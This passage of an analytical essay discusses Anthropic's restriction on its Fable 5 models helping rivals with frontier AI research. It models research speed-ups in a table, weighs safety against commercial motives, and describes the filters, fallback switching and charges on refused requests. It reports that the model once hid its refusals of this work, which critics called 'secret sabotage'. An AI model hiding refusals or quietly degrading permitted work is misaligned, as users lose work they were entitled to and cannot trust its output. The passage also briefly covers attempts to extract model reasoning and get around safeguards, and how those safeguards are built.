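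How much this matters depends on how far a model speeds up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a November estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In June, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

Suppose the leading laboratory is six months of ordinary progress ahead of a rival, and using the best model makes a laboratory 1.9 times as fast. The table shows where the two laboratories stand after six months under four rules.

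| Who may use the best model for frontier research | Leader's progress, in months of ordinary progress | Leader's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 11.4 | 11.4 months |
| Everyone | 11.4 | 6 months |
| Everyone except the leader | 6 | 0.6 months |
| Nobody | 6 | 6 months |

Anthropic's rule is in the top row. Compared with open access, it nearly doubles the leader's advantage without slowing the leader. It therefore addresses Anthropic's concern about less careful developers but not its concern about the overall pace of AI development.

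Howard's rule slows the leader, but his claim that the frontier would not advance goes too far, because the leader's researchers would keep working without the model. The rival would also catch up in less than seven months. If the rival had weak safeguards, a careless developer would then be at the frontier. The choice between the two rules depends largely on whether careless rivals or the leading company's power is the greater worry.

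The real difference is smaller than in these figures, because rivals have strong models of their own and can still get help from Anthropic's weaker ones. If the rival's own model already made its research 1.6 times as fast, the leader's advantage under Anthropic's rule would grow from 6 months to 7.8 months, rather than to 11.4 months.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the new notices in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), but wrote that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better. He had earlier said that Anthropic's justification still felt like science fiction to him. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using its model to build frontier models, and that its serious mistake was hiding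 the restriction.

### Safety or competition?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" made it much more plausible that AI companies had hyped safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Anthropic's own documents contain evidence of both safety and competitive motives. In the system card, Anthropic justifies the restriction by citing the danger of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, a concern it had already published in February. But the card also calls the original restriction a "competitive use" safeguard. And *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, explains the category only by citing the commercial terms' ban on building competing models.

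To judge whether this restriction serves safety or commercial interests, it is more useful to consider whether it would change with the risk than whether it would survive if computing were free, the test used earlier for usage limits. Even with free computing, Anthropic would have both safety and commercial reasons to keep the restriction. A pure safety rule would exempt a rival whose safeguards were as good as Anthropic's and would limit Anthropic's own use of the model if that became dangerous, while a pure commercial rule would do neither. Anthropic's published terms ban competing models whether or not they are safe, which suggests that competition is at least part of the motive.

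A restriction with mixed motives can still reduce risk. Mowshowitz makes roughly this point when he calls the restriction legitimate whatever the motive. The motive matters more for predicting what the company will do later, when safety and profit may conflict.

### The rules since June

By October, the visible filter covered a set of tasks that Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes as narrow: systems for spreading training over many machines, AI chip design, and low-level programs for certain unusual chips. When the filter triggers, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The user can turn off automatic switching and edit the request instead, or report a mistake with a feedback button. The filters also check files and search results that the model reads, so a harmless question about a technical paper could trigger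 one.

Anthropic also charges for requests that it refuses before the model has written anything, if they concern biology, frontier AI development, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It does this to disrupt large-scale efforts to get around its safeguards, and chose these categories because they have few false positives. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000. An honest researcher who had ten such requests refused by mistake would pay 10 cents, plus the cost of any answers from the fallback model.

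Opening more accounts gets around a per-account cap, though not this charge, because 100,000 refusals cost the same whether they come from one account or 1,000. But the amount is trivial for a large company, so the charge is more likely to deter amateurs than a rival laboratory.

In late November, after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's guide for software developers still listed frontier AI development and reasoning extraction as grounds for refusal, but it named Fable 5 and 5.1, not 5.2. The restriction probably applies to 5.2 too, since it is more capable and the terms behind the rule are still in force. Anthropic also promises in the guide that every switch to a fallback model is visible.
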